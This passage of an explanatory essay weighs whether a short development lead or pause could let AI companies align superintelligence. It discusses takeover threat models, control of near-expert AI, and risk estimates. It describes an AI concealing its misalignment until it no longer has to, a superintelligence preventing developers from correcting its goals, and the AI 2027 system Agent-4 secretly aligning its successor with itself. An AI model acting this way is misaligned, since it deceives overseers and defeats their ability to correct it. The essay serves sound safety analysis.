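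Their argument starts with how developers make modern AI systems. Developers train a system instead of writing goals into it, so it may end up with goals they didn't intend. People normally solve problems like this through a lot of trial and error. When early rockets exploded, engineers studied the wreckage and built better ones. But a superintelligence with the wrong goals can prevent its developers from correcting them, so they don't get a second attempt.

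The developers would therefore have to learn from weaker systems. None of those systems has ever been in a position to take over, so nobody has seen what they would do if they were. AI researchers also lack the kind of mature theory that sometimes lets engineers calculate how a design will behave in untested conditions. Nobody today could write a safety manual for AI comparable to a nuclear reactor's. If Anyone Builds It compares AI researchers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl, who neglected their safety manuals but did have them, along with a reactor that scientists understood.

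On this view, it makes no difference whether a careful company or a careless one finishes first, because an AI doesn't pick up its preferences from whoever happens to build it. A company that paused for three months would learn more about its current system, but it still wouldn't know which lessons applied to the next one.

Kokotajlo is less pessimistic, but he doubts that a few months would be enough, for a similar reason. When his interviewer asked why OpenAI couldn't keep learning from incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, he answered that the most dangerous failures may stay hidden. A clever AI system that understands its situation may realise that it is misaligned and conceal this until it no longer has to. The Hugging Face attack left evidence that people could investigate, but a company could go through its whole pause without noticing a system that was hiding its misalignment.

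He also thinks it may be impossible to align a superintelligence while going at full speed, just as nobody can build a safe car without spending anything on safety. Finally, he argues that most things take more than three months, and that this problem is deep and unsolved. Past experience is a sensible starting point, but no earlier project had the help of AI researchers who think 100 times faster than people.

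Even if the argument about a single attempt is right, a short lead could have some value. Three months of work might raise a careful company's chance of success from 5 percent to 8 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares would say nobody should build a system with those odds, and most people would surely agree. But if somebody is going to build it anyway, an 8 percent chance of success is better than a 5 percent chance.

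### Practice on weaker systems and help from AI

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* accepts much of this pessimism. It says that reaching a deep understanding of how to align AI could easily take many years, which developers can't count on having. It still expects that people can "muddle through" in a way that makes a good outcome likely, based on the hypothesis that they can detect serious misalignment in early AGI systems.

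If the hypothesis is right, the first dangerous failures will occur in systems that people can still switch off and retrain. Developers would get many attempts before the one that has to succeed, which would differ only slightly from the attempt before it. Greenblatt's approach is designed to keep that last step small. People hand over to systems no smarter than top human experts, and those systems deal with the much larger step to superintelligence.

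The other half of the reply is that AI help could fit a lot of work into a short time. At 100 times human speed, an AI system does 25 years of thinking in three months. If Kokotajlo's "few years" means three, each of his AI researchers would do 300 years of sequential thinking. So he could agree with an optimist about how fast AI researchers will be but disagree about whether the problem needs 25 or 300 years of thought.

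To fit 300 years of work into three months, AI would have to make it 1,200 times faster. At human speed, less than a tenth of a percent of the work would take the whole three months. Such a speed-up seems out of reach if the work involves long training runs or if people have to understand the results. Fitting in 25 years of work would need a hundredfold speed-up, which is still a lot for work that includes experiments.

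Fast research also has to serve the right goals. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, an AI system called Agent-4 does about ten years' worth of alignment research in two months, as one commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* remembers it. But Agent-4 is misaligned, and it uses the research to align its successor with itself. In a happier ending, developers do a hard reset at a crucial moment. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* calls this more of a "hail mary pass" than a plan, meaning a desperate attempt that happens to work. The scenario shows that Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought success was possible in theory, but it isn't evidence that two months would usually be enough.

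The two sides disagree most about whether lessons from weaker systems still apply to stronger ones. Companies could gather evidence on this now by recording which repairs still work in the next generation of models and which failures return in a form that the old tests miss. The repairs that Chen and colleagues' agents made carried over to larger models, but only for known failures in models that had little ability to hide anything. A short pause would look much more useful if repairs kept working through several large jumps in capability, but if they repeatedly failed, it would be hard to defend a plan that relies on practice on weaker systems.

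They also disagree about whether AI will be able to do the hardest safety research before it becomes too dangerous to use. Those who want a complete halt tend to think that any system capable of this research will already be untrustworthy. Larsen isn't confident, but he thinks it's plausible that people can control systems at that level, and even ones that are somewhat smarter in certain areas, and get crucial work out of them.

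How much lead is enough also depends on whether experiments can solve the hardest part of the problem. In the debate about ordinary machine-learning research, another participant was baffled that so many alignment researchers had given up on properly understanding how to build a safe system. He thought they had come to rely on AI to do the work without thinking this through in detail. AI helpers could run many experiments in three months, but those experiments may not reveal the missing piece if it is a new concept.

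### What the numbers are worth

All these figures are personal judgements from a small number of people who know one another. Greenblatt, Larsen and Kokotajlo worked together on *AI 2040*, and Yudkowsky and Soares have been colleagues for years. Two of them may agree because they have discussed the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

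Nobody has a record of being right about this question either, because no project has yet used a lead this way and handed its work to AI. Some of these people do have good records on related questions. Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in a 2025 AI forecasting contest. That is a good reason to take him seriously on how quickly AI will improve and how much it will help researchers, but much weaker evidence that he can estimate how much a four-month pause would lower the takeover risk.

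Views on the overall danger differ widely. In a survey from February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields agreed to share their estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range from 5 to 95 percent. The question covered every cause, including pandemics and war, and didn't mention leads.

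Some of this spread comes from the survey's wording. A few respondents didn't count a future in which AI is in charge but human values still shape what happens. But a critic objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared one outlook, and guessed that this group represented only about 30 percent of the thinking about such risks. A broader group would probably have disagreed even more.

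In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues deliberately brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. They included worried experts and sceptics, most of whom were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The worried experts gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 percent. By the sceptics' estimate, even a pause that removed all of this risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

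Rosenberg and colleagues then had the two groups look for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Larsen's survey could include similar questions about leads, such as whether a repair made in 2027 will still work on the best models of 2028, or when AI will solve a conceptual problem that experts have solved but not published. The answers wouldn't measure takeover risk directly, but they would help show whose view of the curve to trust.

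Until then, the figures are more useful for comparing two courses of action than for deciding whether either is safe. One adviser might think a pause lowers the risk from 50 to 40 percent, and another might think it lowers the risk from 90 to 87 percent. Both have reason to recommend the pause if it doesn't let a more dangerous competitor take the lead, although only the first would expect the company to succeed.
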